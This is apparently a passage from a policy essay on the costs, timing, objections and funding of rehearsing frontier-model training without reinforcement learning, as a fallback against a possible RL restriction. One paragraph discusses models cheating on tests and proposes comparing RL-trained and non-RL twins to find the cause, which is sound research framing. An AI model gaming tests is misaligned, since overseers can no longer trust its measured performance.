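The best interval between rehearsals is about 19 months, and anything between one and three years does nearly as well. The rate of forgetting has little effect on the timing. The best interval is still about 18 months if the extra saving halves every six months, and about two years if it halves every two years. Faster forgetting mainly makes rehearsals less worthwhile, because each one stays useful for a shorter time.

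The price of a rehearsal affects the timing much more. A developer could start the rehearsal from its ordinary production run, taking the model after SFT and applying more SFT and DPO instead of RL. If this cut the cost from $20 million to $5 million, the best interval between rehearsals would fall to about eight months, which might mean rehearsing on almost every new base model.

If a rehearsal costs $20 million and the other assumptions are unchanged, rehearsing is not worth the cost at any interval unless the yearly chance of a restriction is above about 3%. If a week is worth only $10 million, the chance has to be above 15%. Below those levels, the developer should stick to records, small runs and tests of its models before RL.

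Readiness won't decline as smoothly as the formula assumes. A new architecture could make last month's rehearsal nearly useless, while a rehearsal might remain almost as useful after three similar base models in a row. A developer would do better to schedule full-size runs around changes in its base models than by the calendar. It could do a full-size run when a small trial gives an unexpected result, as Olmo Hybrid did, or when about two years have passed since the last full-size run.

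### Objections to rehearsing

A company might worry that a working fallback would make it easier for a government to restrict RL. This gives a developer that opposes restrictions a motive to stay unprepared or keep its results secret. Anyone who wants an emergency restriction to be possible would count the same effect as a benefit. The effect also means $p$ may rise once a reserve exists, so the company and the public can reach opposite conclusions from the same calculation.

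I think false assurance is a more serious problem. A regulator who saw only the Tülu 3 averages would conclude that giving up RL lowers scores by one point, although the drop on MATH was over seven points and none of the tests involved hours of unsupervised work. Executives might also put off work on safer RL because they believed they could stop using RL at any time. Developers can reduce this risk by reporting every rehearsal's result along with its date, base model, scores on long tasks and any use of RL-trained teachers.

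Rehearsals also use compute and staff that could otherwise help make RL safer. The compute is modest compared with what RL uses. For the large Olmo 3 reasoning model, the final SFT and DPO runs took about a fifth as many GPU-hours as the final RL runs. Staff time is a more serious concern, because the people who can judge a frontier model trained without RL could also help find out why an RL-trained model misbehaves.

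A rehearsal could help researchers investigate why models cheat on tests, because it produces two models from the same base, one trained with RL and one without. If both try to cheat, RL is probably not the only cause. If only the RL-trained model does, its RL training is a good place to start looking for the cause. This comparison would be useful even if no restriction ever arrives, so it may justify some full-size runs that their insurance value alone would not.

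The concern about capabilities is stronger for rehearsals than for maintaining published methods. A team trying to get the best model it can from SFT and DPO will create better training data, and its colleagues will want to use that data before RL, as Ettinger et al. did with theirs. A laboratory could limit this by freezing its recipe and only measuring how well it works on each new base model, but it would then be somewhat less ready to use the fallback. If the data would clearly improve the main product, the company is likely to create it anyway, and the rehearsal adds little to the risk.

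### Who would pay

In the low case, a company would spend $20 million on a full-size run for a benefit worth $0.5 million a year, so it has no commercial reason to do the run. The public might still gain from having companies that could obey an emergency rule quickly, but $V$ counts only the company's own revenue. Public or shared funding could make up the difference. The arrangements below are suggestions inferred from this gap, not existing proposals.

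Public funding for the skills involved has a small precedent. The US National Science Foundation supports Ai2's open models through the OMAI project, which Ai2 says has helped speed up work including Olmo Hybrid. A similar grant could pay for an open model of a few hundred billion parameters, with its developers finishing the training as well as they can without RL. Five companies could also split the cost of a $20 million run at $4 million each. All of them would learn how to judge such a model, but each would still need small trials on its own base models, because a recipe that suits one base model may not suit another.

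Only frontier developers can rehearse on their unreleased models. A government could pay for the compute, or make periodic rehearsals a condition of large public contracts. It would be much cheaper to require developers to test every new frontier model just before RL begins and give the scores to a regulator. The model already exists at that point, so the developer would pay only for the tests.
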